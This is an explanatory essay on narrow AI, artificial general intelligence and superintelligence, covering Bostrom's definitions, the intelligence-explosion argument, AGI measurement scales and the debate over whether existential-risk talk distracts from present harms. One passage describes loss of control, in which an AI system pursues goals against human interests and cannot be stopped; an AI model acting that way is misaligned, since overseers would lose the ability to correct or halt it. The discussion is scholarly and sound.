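# Narrow AI, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and whether talk of the last two distracts from present harms

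## The three kinds of AI and the dispute over where to look

Philosophers and computer scientists commonly sort artificial intelligence (AI) by how many things a system can do and how well it does them. Narrow AI is a system competent in one domain, such as a chess program that can beat every living grandmaster but cannot assess a loan application. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system competent across roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, such as one that could keep a firm's accounts, learn to teach physics and plan a family's move abroad. Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, such as a hypothetical system that outdoes the best human scientists and negotiators at their own work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

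Other terms overlap with these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks for policymakers, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as writing text, making images and operating a computer. This definition requires no particular level of skill, so general-purpose AI is not a synonym for AGI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Politicians can use such terms more loosely. US President Donald Trump proposed to the United Nations in September 2026 that frontier AI simply be called "super intelligence" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*).

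Since the mid-2010s critics have made the distraction claim, which holds that attention to AGI and superintelligence draws concern, money and political time away from the damage AI already does. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes an early version from a 2016 New York Times article by Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, who called worries about existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The claim became prominent again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That month the science writer Philip Ball published a column headlined *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026).

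The claim that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms is about cause and effect, and it can be true or false whether or not superintelligence is possible. Discussing a danger, real or imaginary, may or may not draw attention away from other concerns.

### Present harms and long-range risks

Present harms are those that deployed AI systems already cause. Prunkl and Whittlestone list biased algorithms, threats to privacy and self-driving car accidents among the usual examples. Bias often comes from the data a system uses. Predictive policing software, for instance, uses past police records to forecast where crime will occur. If officers patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily than its crime warranted, the records overstate crime there, and police who follow the forecasts send even more patrols there.

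Deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or images of people saying or doing things they never said or did, cause harm more directly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that generative AI makes them cheap to produce in bulk. The harm ranges from a sexual image of one person to false news that weakens a country's trust in what it sees.

It is harder to establish whether AI is already causing job losses. The same work cites research by the Bank of Korea, which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, or 94%. But exposure generally means that AI could do or assist with much of the work, and the figure does not separate jobs that AI replaced from jobs that disappeared for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues report that research in the United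 States and Denmark found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI, or its use of AI, and overall employment, but several other studies found that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen since late 2022.

Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), adds health care and war to the list, arguing that exaggerated claims about what AI can do have encouraged people to use it in both before it is ready. There is at least some data on health care. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions researchers asked.

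Long-range risks are possible damage from AI more capable than today's. The gravest are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible dystopia. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to extinction because the dispute over AI is mostly about that outcome. It describes two routes to extinction. One is accident or misuse. For example, a small group might use AI to design and make a lethal pathogen, which would not require AGI. The other is an AI system that pursues goals in conflict with human interests and that people can no longer stop.

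Researchers call this second danger loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

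"Long-range" refers to the AI's capability, not to how soon the damage could come. Coxon's warning was about the present decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote in a post that the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years is more than 10%. Marcus (2026) reproduces and disputes the post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

Many writers speak of "near-term" and "long-term" issues instead, and Prunkl and Whittlestone show how much confusion that causes. The labels conflate how capable the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Software that a welfare office uses today could entrench inequality for generations, so its technology is near-term but its potential impact is long-term. In their best example, from 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey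 in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

### Two research communities

AI safety and AI ethics are the two research communities most involved in the dispute. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal beginnings of both to the mid-2010s. AI safety grew around the control of advanced systems and draws on writings by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about AGI as an existential risk. AI ethics grew from older studies of technology and society, and gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible harm. It focuses on fairness, accountability, transparency and the experience of the people affected. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports that safety researchers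 often trace failures to objectives that designers specified badly, while ethics researchers tend to trace them to social and technical systems that carry old inequalities into software.

The boundary between the two communities is loose. Both study how to make opaque models understandable and how to keep people able to supervise them, and Bo and colleagues describe AI safety as having broadened in response to its critics. The dispute also doesn't run strictly between the two communities. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but he is among the sharpest critics of talk about extinction.

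### Four versions of the distraction claim

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the tension between the communities as a struggle over scarce resources, among them attention, public awareness and funding. "Distraction" could mean that present harms lose any of these, and evidence of one loss does not establish another. It helps to split the claim into four versions, one for each resource that present harms supposedly lose.

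The public-concern version of the distraction argument holds that people who hear about machines ending humanity worry less about biased decisions or deepfakes. Sinha writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked popular discourse and policy conversations about AI" in September 2026, and that this has happened about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. That is one observer's informal count of what people were discussing, and people can hear more about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes.

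The research version of the argument concerns scarce talent and money. Roytburg and Miller summarise the charge that a focus on unlikely but enormous risks diverts people and funds from harms that already fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. They call the result "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative dangers. Marcus estimates that people who warn of extinction have attracted perhaps close to a billion dollars in funding, if not more. Even if he is right, we can't conclude from this that anyone studying present harms went without funding.

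Legislatures and ministries can take up only so many subjects in a year, and the political-agenda version of the distraction claim holds that long-range risks fill time that lawmakers would have spent on, say, rules for hiring software. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction claim from press articles as a set of explicit premises, one of which is that talk of existential risk leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at potential future AI. They also report a variant from the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that political leaders use existential risk to divert attention from their own failure to deal with present problems.

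In the company-scrutiny version, a firm that warns of superintelligence may look responsible, even indispensable, while its current products escape examination by regulators, journalists and courts. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Marcus argues that a decade of talk about extinction has made the frontier companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists put in billions more with each new alarm. If so, the companies could become harder to regulate even if public worry about present harms stayed constant. But this argument needs evidence that investors were responding to the alarms and not just to the companies' fast-growing products.

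### The counterfactual test

Each version is true only if the scarce resource would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to research on controlling superintelligence. If it would otherwise have spent the money on pandemic prevention, research on biased algorithms has lost nothing. Research on biased algorithms has lost $4 million if the foundation would have given it that much and spent the rest elsewhere.

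Distraction means that present harms receive less money, time or concern than they would have if long-range risks had drawn less attention. We can observe only what they do receive, which is why trends mislead people on both sides. If funding for work on present harms rises from $20 million to $30 million, there may still have been distraction, since the total might have reached $40 million without it. If funding falls to $15 million, there may have been none, since donors might have been losing interest in the whole subject. Present harms could also receive more, because alarm about superintelligence could bring in people who then start to care about deepfakes.

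Whether discussion of long-range risks takes attention or resources away from present harms depends partly on whether the total can grow. A legislature's debating time is nearly fixed within a session, so a bill on long-range risks must displace something, though possibly a bill unrelated to AI. Research money can grow when new donors arrive. Concern has no obvious limit, and a person may worry more about everything. A hearing about extinction might reduce scrutiny of a company's current products by steering questions away from them, or increase it by giving someone a chance to ask about them.

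For each effect that critics attribute to talk of existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. The criticism holds only if the answer to all three questions is yes.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Since nobody can observe *B*, researchers have to come at the question indirectly, and no single method covers all four versions.

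Philosophers can test whether the claim that talk of AGI and superintelligence distracts from present harms follows from its premises. If a critic moves from "companies talk about extinction" to "regulators neglect bias", they can identify the missing step and what would have to be true for the inference to hold. But they need evidence, not just argument, to settle how often regulators behave that way.

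Experiments come closest to measuring the counterfactual, at least for opinion. A researcher might give one random group an article about AI catastrophe and another an article on an unrelated subject, then ask everyone how much they worry about bias or lost jobs. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference beyond chance is an effect of the article. Such an experiment bears directly on the public-concern version but much less on the others, because the participants don't allocate research budgets or schedule bills, and reading one article is very different from following years of news coverage.

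The main evidence on money, research and lawmaking is counts of papers, grants, news stories and bills. These records cover long periods and real decisions, and they show where effort went. They give *A*, but inferring *B* from them requires an assumption about what funders or lawmakers would have done instead.

Surveys show what people say they prioritise. If respondents rank deepfakes above extinction, extinction has not taken over their concerns. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the ranking would have been different had they heard less about extinction, or whether anyone who controls a budget or votes in parliament acts on the same ranking.

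Case studies closely follow one episode, such as a summit or the passage of a bill, and can show how displacement happens. From drafts and minutes, researchers might learn, for instance, that officials dropped a clause on bias to make room for one on loss of control. That would give little indication of how common displacement is, particularly because people tend to write about dramatic episodes.

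## How Bostrom draws the distinction

Bostrom developed his distinction in stages, beginning with superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that surpassed every physicist but had poor social skills would not qualify. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and whether it would be a single computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

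Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, such as design an airliner, but he excluded them because they are not intellects and because they perform much worse than a single human brain in many fields. He noted, for example, that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The exclusion matters for any warning about superintelligence because, if a large company counted, people would have lived alongside superintelligence for centuries and would have little new to fear.

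The 1998 paper is vaguer about what comes before superintelligence. Bostrom mostly called it "human-level" AI, and the term AGI appears only in a 2008 postscript. He used "artificial general intelligence" for the human-level stage in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book. Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence appear together in a chapter he wrote with Yudkowsky.

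### From a refused mortgage to extinction

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) begins with an example of what critics would now call a present harm. A bank uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. When the algorithm is tested on ten real applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

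How easy this is to explain depends on how the bank built the algorithm. If it is a complicated neural network, finding the reason may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree, which decides through a series of readable questions, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born in or once lived in very poor areas. In that case, the addresses act as a proxy for race, so withholding race from the algorithm has no effect.

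Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that an algorithm that takes over a social task from people must meet the social requirements of that task. Outsiders must be able to inspect it, and people must be able to predict its decisions well enough to plan their lives, which is also why courts follow precedent. It must withstand manipulation, so that a smuggler can't hide a pistol from a baggage scanner by packing an oddly shaped object next to it. And some identifiable person must be responsible for its mistakes. They remark that machine-learning journals seldom discussed such criteria.

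The chapter then says that such algorithms lack generality. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't play checkers, let alone drive a car or make a scientific discovery. Almost every animal is limited in the same way. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver can't learn to build a hive, whereas a human can learn to do both by watching. Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that human intelligence may not be truly general either, since people are better at some cognitive tasks than others, but it applies far more widely than that of any other species.

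The last part covers superintelligence, and the possible harm grows from an unjustly refused mortgage to human extinction. One of the founding texts of AI safety therefore treats algorithmic discrimination and extinction as parts of a single subject. But discrimination and the other problems of narrow systems fill less than two of the manuscript's seventeen pages, and the conclusion is that current AI raises few ethical issues beyond those already raised by the design of cars or power plants.

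A critic could cite that sentence as an example of talk of superintelligence making present harms look small. Strictly, the sentence is about how new the problems are, not how grave they are, and discriminatory lending is certainly old. But it is hard to reconcile with the mortgage example, because a loan officer who turns away black applicants can at least be questioned in court, while a bank using an unreadable neural network can truthfully answer that nobody knows why it refused them.

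### Why generality changes the safety problem

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that making a general system safe is a different kind of problem from making a narrow one safe. In their first example, the designer of a toaster imagines bread and what the heating element will do to it, and builds accordingly. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind. If someone puts a cloth in the slot, it may catch fire, because nobody planned for cloth. Engineers make a nuclear reactor safe in much the same way, by listing what could happen inside it, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and making sure that none of these events leads to catastrophe.

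This method already fails for chess, because there are far too many positions for programmers to enter a good move for each. Even if they could, the machine would play only as well as they did, and Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov. To build a program stronger than themselves, they had to give up predicting its moves. Their confidence in it rested on the consequences of those moves, which they could still predict would tend to lead to a win.

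Deep Blue's moves, however, affected only the chess game, where the rules define winning exactly. A general system would act in thousands of settings, including some that no one had ever encountered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare it to human beings, who walked on the Moon although none of their ancestors had ever dealt with a vacuum. No list of permitted actions could cover so many settings, so the designer has to specify something like "do only what will not harm people", which works only if the system can foresee the consequences of its actions.

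Checking a general system's safety is also different, because an inspector can't try it in every situation and must instead establish what it is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this is uncomfortable. They imagine an aircraft engineer who has no idea whether the new plane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises it is very safe.

The argument explains well why lists fail for general systems, but its claim that narrow systems are easy by comparison is weaker. The bank tried to keep its mortgage algorithm from discriminating by hiding applicants' race, but the algorithm still discriminated through their addresses, a route nobody had listed. The problem was manageable because everyone could agree on a test within the domain, namely whether equally qualified applicants received equal treatment. Generality makes the problem much worse because there is no agreed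 test of that kind for a system that might run a hospital one day and negotiate a treaty the next.

### The book's definition and the forms of superintelligence

Most people now quote the definition from Bostrom's 2014 book. He calls an intellect of any kind superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The wording is close to his 1998 definition and again leaves consciousness aside. Bostrom explains why in a passage quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025): his main concern is what such an intellect would cause.

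The book also allows for what Erler and Müller describe as "domain-specific" superintelligence, which vastly surpasses people at one kind of task and is useless outside it. Their examples are Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a Google program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. A domain-specific superintelligence is a kind of narrow AI, so a company's claim to have built a "superintelligent" system for reading X-rays does not imply that it has built AGI. Without a qualifier, "superintelligence" means the general kind.

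Bostrom describes three forms of general superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks better, not just faster, and can solve problems that people in practice never could, just as people can solve problems that chimpanzees can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance is far beyond anything that exists now.

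The computer scientist Yorick Wilks objects to counting speed as a form of superintelligence. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), he points out that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. But Bostrom's definition excludes calculators at any speed, because they can't do all that a human mind can do. Wilks's stronger objection is that thinking faster doesn't speed up the rest of the world. A mind running a million times faster than ours would still have to wait weeks for bacteria to grow or a parcel to arrive.

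Bostrom also claims that any form of superintelligence could eventually create the other forms. Wilks finds this odd, since faster processors alone have not produced better AI. But the claim seems to be about research. A team of engineers who could do a century's work in an afternoon might well design a mind better than their own, even if working faster did not improve their own thinking.

Collective superintelligence fits poorly with the 1998 paper, which ruled out companies partly because they were not intellects at all. According to the definition that *Collective superintelligence*, an online reference entry, takes from the 2014 book, a group of smaller intellects can qualify if, taken as a whole, it does far better than any existing mind or organisation in a wide variety of broad fields. Bostrom had moved towards this view in 2009, when he wrote that scientific journals, peer review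 and the patent system all improve humanity's collective intelligence. Under the book's definition, being a group no longer disqualifies companies, but today's are not nearly capable enough to qualify.

*Are corporations superintelligent*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, shows where corporations fall short of superintelligence. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because people can divide such work into pieces small enough for one person and do them in parallel. Adding staff helps much less with work that one mind has to do in sequence.

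Bostrom ties the new threshold for collective superintelligence to the early twenty-first century, and grants that present-day humanity could look nearly superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene. What counts as collective superintelligence therefore depends on who is measuring and when. The definition for a single mind is more stable, since human abilities without tools change slowly, but it also changes slightly within the book. Wilks quotes a version that requires superiority over "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", and "many" is a lower bar than "virtually all".

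### Breadth and level

Bostrom classifies systems by breadth, the range of tasks they can handle, and level, how well they do those tasks compared with people. In *Superintelligent*, an entry for a reference site, Yudkowsky divides level within a domain into five steps: worse than most people, about as good as people, better than nearly everyone nearly all the time, better than everyone by a wide margin, and optimal, meaning nothing could do better. A superintelligence is at one of the top two steps in every domain. The optimal step is needed because some tasks leave no room to outperform people, such as noughts and crosses, where a careful child could draw against a superintelligence.

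| System | Breadth | Level | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modern chess engine | Chess | Far above every human | Narrow AI, and superintelligent within its domain |
| An adult human | Very wide | Human | General intelligence, though not artificial |
| A hypothetical AI that can learn any office job and do it as well as a competent employee | About as wide as a human's | Human | AGI |
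| A hypothetical AI that far outdoes the best specialist in virtually every field | At least as wide as a human's | Far above every human | Superintelligence |

The table shows why it is misleading to treat narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as successive steps on a single scale. A chess engine that became an AGI would be able to do far more kinds of tasks, but it could get worse at chess. An AGI that became a superintelligence would rise in level of ability, but its breadth might hardly change.

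Each row of the table also has just one entry for level, so the scheme leaves out the fact that a real system can be brilliant at some things and hopeless at others. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should expect this unevenness in AI, whose construction and history are nothing like ours. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's notion of "savant" systems, which far surpass people in some areas and fall far below them in others. A savant system might do a wide variety of work without ever going through a stage at which it resembled a normal person, so anyone waiting for a human-like machine as the sign that superintelligence is near could miss its approach.

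Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the categories altogether because every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others. That goes further than their argument requires. The chess engine and the office worker differ in breadth, as they accept, and a category can be useful without sharp boundaries. Their argument does undermine any confident announcement that AGI arrived on a particular day, and it explains why the scales researchers built later tend to grade systems by degree.

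### Why AGI would lead to superintelligence, and how fast

Bostrom has held since the 1990s that once AI reaches the human level, superintelligence will follow soon. His oldest reason is that people use their intelligence to design AI, so a machine with human abilities could design it too. It would help build a better machine, which would be better at building the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

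The 1998 paper adds reasons that don't depend on machines redesigning themselves. An AI of human ability would think twice as fast on hardware twice as fast, and a few such upgrades would give what Bostrom then called "weak superintelligence". Software is also easy to copy. A person must train for years to become a surgeon, but once one AI had mastered surgery, others could load what it learned. Success would also attract money, because each improvement at that stage would be worth so much.

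In 2009 Bostrom described one scenario in which a machine that could rewrite itself became radically superintelligent within weeks or even hours, though he wrote in the same essay that the change might be more gradual. According to Brundage's review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Bostrom grants in the book that a slow transition is possible but thinks people should take the fast and moderate ones quite seriously.

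The book condenses the argument into a formula:

dI/dt = O / R

*I* is the system's intelligence and *t* is time, so the left side is the rate at which intelligence grows. *O* is "optimization power", the skilled effort put into improving the system. *R* is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. While people do the work, *O* depends on staff and budgets. Beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system does most of the work of improving itself, so *O* rises as *I* rises.

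Suppose the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, so that *O* = *cI*, where *c* is a constant. If *R* stays the same, growth is exponential. A system that doubles its intelligence in the first year doubles it again in the second, and after ten years it is about a thousand times as intelligent as when it began. If *R* also rises in proportion to intelligence, so that *R* = *kI*, the two *I*s cancel and the rate becomes *c*/*k*. The system then improves by the same amount each year, and there is no explosion. If *R* rises faster than intelligence, progress slows even though the system doing the research keeps getting more capable.

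Wilks dismisses the formula as decoration because nobody can measure *O* or *R*. He is right that it can't yield a date, but it does show where people disagree, because nearly everything depends on how fast the difficulty rises. Brundage collects three doubts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit AI, as it may limit human intelligence. He thought this could be why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned the link between effort and results because she had found surprisingly little evidence that technologies progress faster with more funding. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just our name for having many good mental tools, so there is no one place to improve it and no obvious way for a single project to race ahead of everyone else.

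By contrast, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that AI systems could plausibly become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. Its reasoning is mostly that nothing we know about the limits of prediction sets a meaningful ceiling on AI's abilities or a minimum time for reaching them. This leaves the fast scenario possible but doesn't make it likely.

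Most of these exchanges took place before AI could do much AI research, but there is now some evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models inside Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025, and attributed this mostly to AI agents that help with the research. The kind of feedback Bostrom described is therefore under way, and it began before people agreed that AGI existed. One doubling isn't enough to show whether recalcitrance will stay low enough for the process to keep accelerating.

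How soon AGI arrives is a separate question from how quickly superintelligence follows it, and Bostrom has been more cautious about when AGI will arrive than his reputation suggests. In a 1998 paper, he estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005. No human-level AI appeared, which fits his statement that hardware would not be enough without the right software. The paper had set out a case for superhuman AI in the first third of this century, but in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at below 50%.

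### Where the words came from

Bostrom coined few of the terms in this debate. I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky credit "weak superintelligence" to the writer Vernor Vinge, who used it in 1993 for a human-like mind that runs much faster than a human one.

The oldest alternative to the term "AGI" is "strong AI", which still causes confusion. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 to name a view he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. He used "weak AI" for the position that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle's distinction does not depend on how many tasks a machine can do. A computer that did every human job without experiencing anything would not contradict Searle, and it could still be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

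The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" differently, to mean machines with roughly human abilities, and "narrow AI" to mean the opposite. In a 2005 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he described narrow AI as performing "a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence".

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The phrase did not catch on. Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* recounts how it was proposed again. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, *Real AI*, was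 too controversial, so he asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the term but preferred it to the alternatives. Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning, and the term also implied that other systems, such as Deep Blue, were weak, which seemed rude to their makers. Goertzel learned about Gubrud's paper only years later.

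Gubrud and Goertzel both applied the term AGI to machines at or above the human level, so in their usage a superintelligence is also an AGI. Many later writers reserve the term for the stage before superintelligence. As a result, two people can disagree about whether a future system would be AGI or superintelligence only because they define the terms differently.

People now commonly rank AI as artificial narrow, general or super intelligence (ANI, AGI and ASI). *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn's submission to the United Nations from the Millennium Project, a futures research group, uses all three terms in its abstract. It is unclear who popularised this ranking. Many people associate it with Bostrom, but neither "ANI" nor "ASI" appears in his 1998 paper, his 2009 essay or the chapter with Yudkowsky, which uses the term "domain-specific" AI. In the book he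 often writes of "human-level machine intelligence".

The idea that AI advances through stages on a single scale, whatever the stages are called, owes something to Bostrom. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage from his book in which an AI system starts far below a human baseline, draws level with it, matches the combined intellect of humanity and finally attains "strong superintelligence".

### Whether "intelligence" keeps one meaning

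The most serious conceptual objection to Bostrom is that he means different things by "intelligence" at different points in his argument, and there is good textual evidence for it. In the 2009 essay, intelligence is a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. In the growth formula it is a single quantity, *I*, which can rise or fall. Brundage reports that in the book's discussion of motivation, intelligence is a measure of how well an agent achieves its goals. Bostrom uses this last sense to defend the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so that a being as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass.

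According to the objection, each step of the argument relies on a different meaning of "intelligence". If intelligence is a panoply of capacities, a superintelligence would be good at designing AI because that is one of them. But a collection of capacities has no single size that can double every year, so the intelligence explosion seems to require a single quantity. The orthogonality thesis then works best if intelligence is only skill at reaching goals. If it includes wisdom and moral reflection, we might expect a superintelligence to notice that counting grass is pointless. If the objection is right, Bostrom is frightening people with a machine that he assumes has every human ability when it takes power, but lacks several, such as wisdom and moral reflection, when it chooses its aims.

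The objection seriously weakens the formula. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why no neutral number for overall intelligence is available. For example, suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 at each of proving theorems, translating and making sense of a cluttered room, while an AI scores 95, 90 and 20. With equal weights, the AI averages 68 and comes out ahead. If the cluttered room counts for half and the other tasks for a quarter each, the AI averages 56 and falls behind, and neither weighting is the correct one.

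The definition of superintelligence has less of this problem than the definition of AGI does. A machine that scored 99 on all three tasks would beat the person under any weighting, so nobody would need to choose one. The phrase "virtually all domains" brings back a little of the difficulty, because someone has to decide which exceptions are minor. But the definition of AGI, as competence "across roughly the range" of human tasks, depends heavily on what we decide to count.

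The feedback argument can also work without treating intelligence as a single quantity. It requires only that AI gets better at AI research and that this research then improves many other abilities, each at its own pace. Hanson's doubt still applies, because progress in theorem proving may do little for social skill. The slowest abilities to improve would determine when, or whether, a system surpassed people in virtually all domains. A system with uneven abilities could arrive much earlier and might be dangerous even without the missing skills.

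Being able to reason about morality doesn't guarantee being moved by it, since some people understand ethics very well and behave badly. To show that a superintelligence would abandon a pointless or harmful goal, a critic has to argue that sufficiently good reasoning changes what a reasoner wants, which philosophers have disputed for centuries. Bostrom's side also has something to prove, because the possibility of a superintelligence whose goal is to count blades of grass doesn't show how likely engineers are to build one.

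## Where the AI systems of 2026 fall on the distinction

The best AI systems of 2026 are much too broad to count as narrow AI. A single model can prove theorems, operate a computer, translate and answer medical questions. But its abilities are so uneven that people disagree about whether it is an AGI, and nobody has shown a system that meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Some of the disagreement about AGI is over facts, such as how much a model can do without help. More of it is over how capable a system must be to qualify, and researchers have set several thresholds.

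### From categories to scales

Levels of AGI, a framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023, classifies AI systems as narrow or general and rates their performance against that of adults who have the relevant skill. A translation program, for example, is compared with people who know both languages. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

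A chess engine is narrow and superhuman. The DeepMind researchers judged the ChatGPT of 2023 to be general but only emerging. A system that is general and competent comes closest to what most people mean by AGI, and one that is general and superhuman is a superintelligence. A general system's grade is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a competent AGI could be superhuman at arithmetic and poor at reading maps.

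The grid has five grades of performance but only two of generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that generality also comes in degrees. AlphaZero plays three board games, a programming agent might write code, manage servers and answer customers' bug reports, and a frontier model does far more than that. If the only labels are "narrow" and "general", the programming agent has to be grouped with either AlphaZero or the frontier model, though it resembles neither. The two labels also hide any growth in breadth within each category, which is a serious gap if Bostrom and Yudkowsky were right that breadth makes a system hard to check for safety.

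### A score out of one hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a percentage instead of the grid. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests, and it underlies most modern IQ tests. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and made each worth 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI. They adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. For example, a tester might ask the AI to retell a story after a delay, say what is wrong with a picture, or work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

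| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2% | 4% |
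| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

OpenAI's models gained 30 points in two years, and none of the gain came from long-term memory or speed. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, so although it could explain calculus to a student, it could not reliably get to know that student over a term.

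Equal weighting lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another, although in most jobs the abilities depend on each other. Suppose assistant A earns 9 points out of 10 for each of ten abilities, while assistant B earns 10 for nine of them and 0 for long-term memory storage. Both score 90%, but an accounts department that used B would have to explain its filing rules again every morning, and B would never improve with experience.

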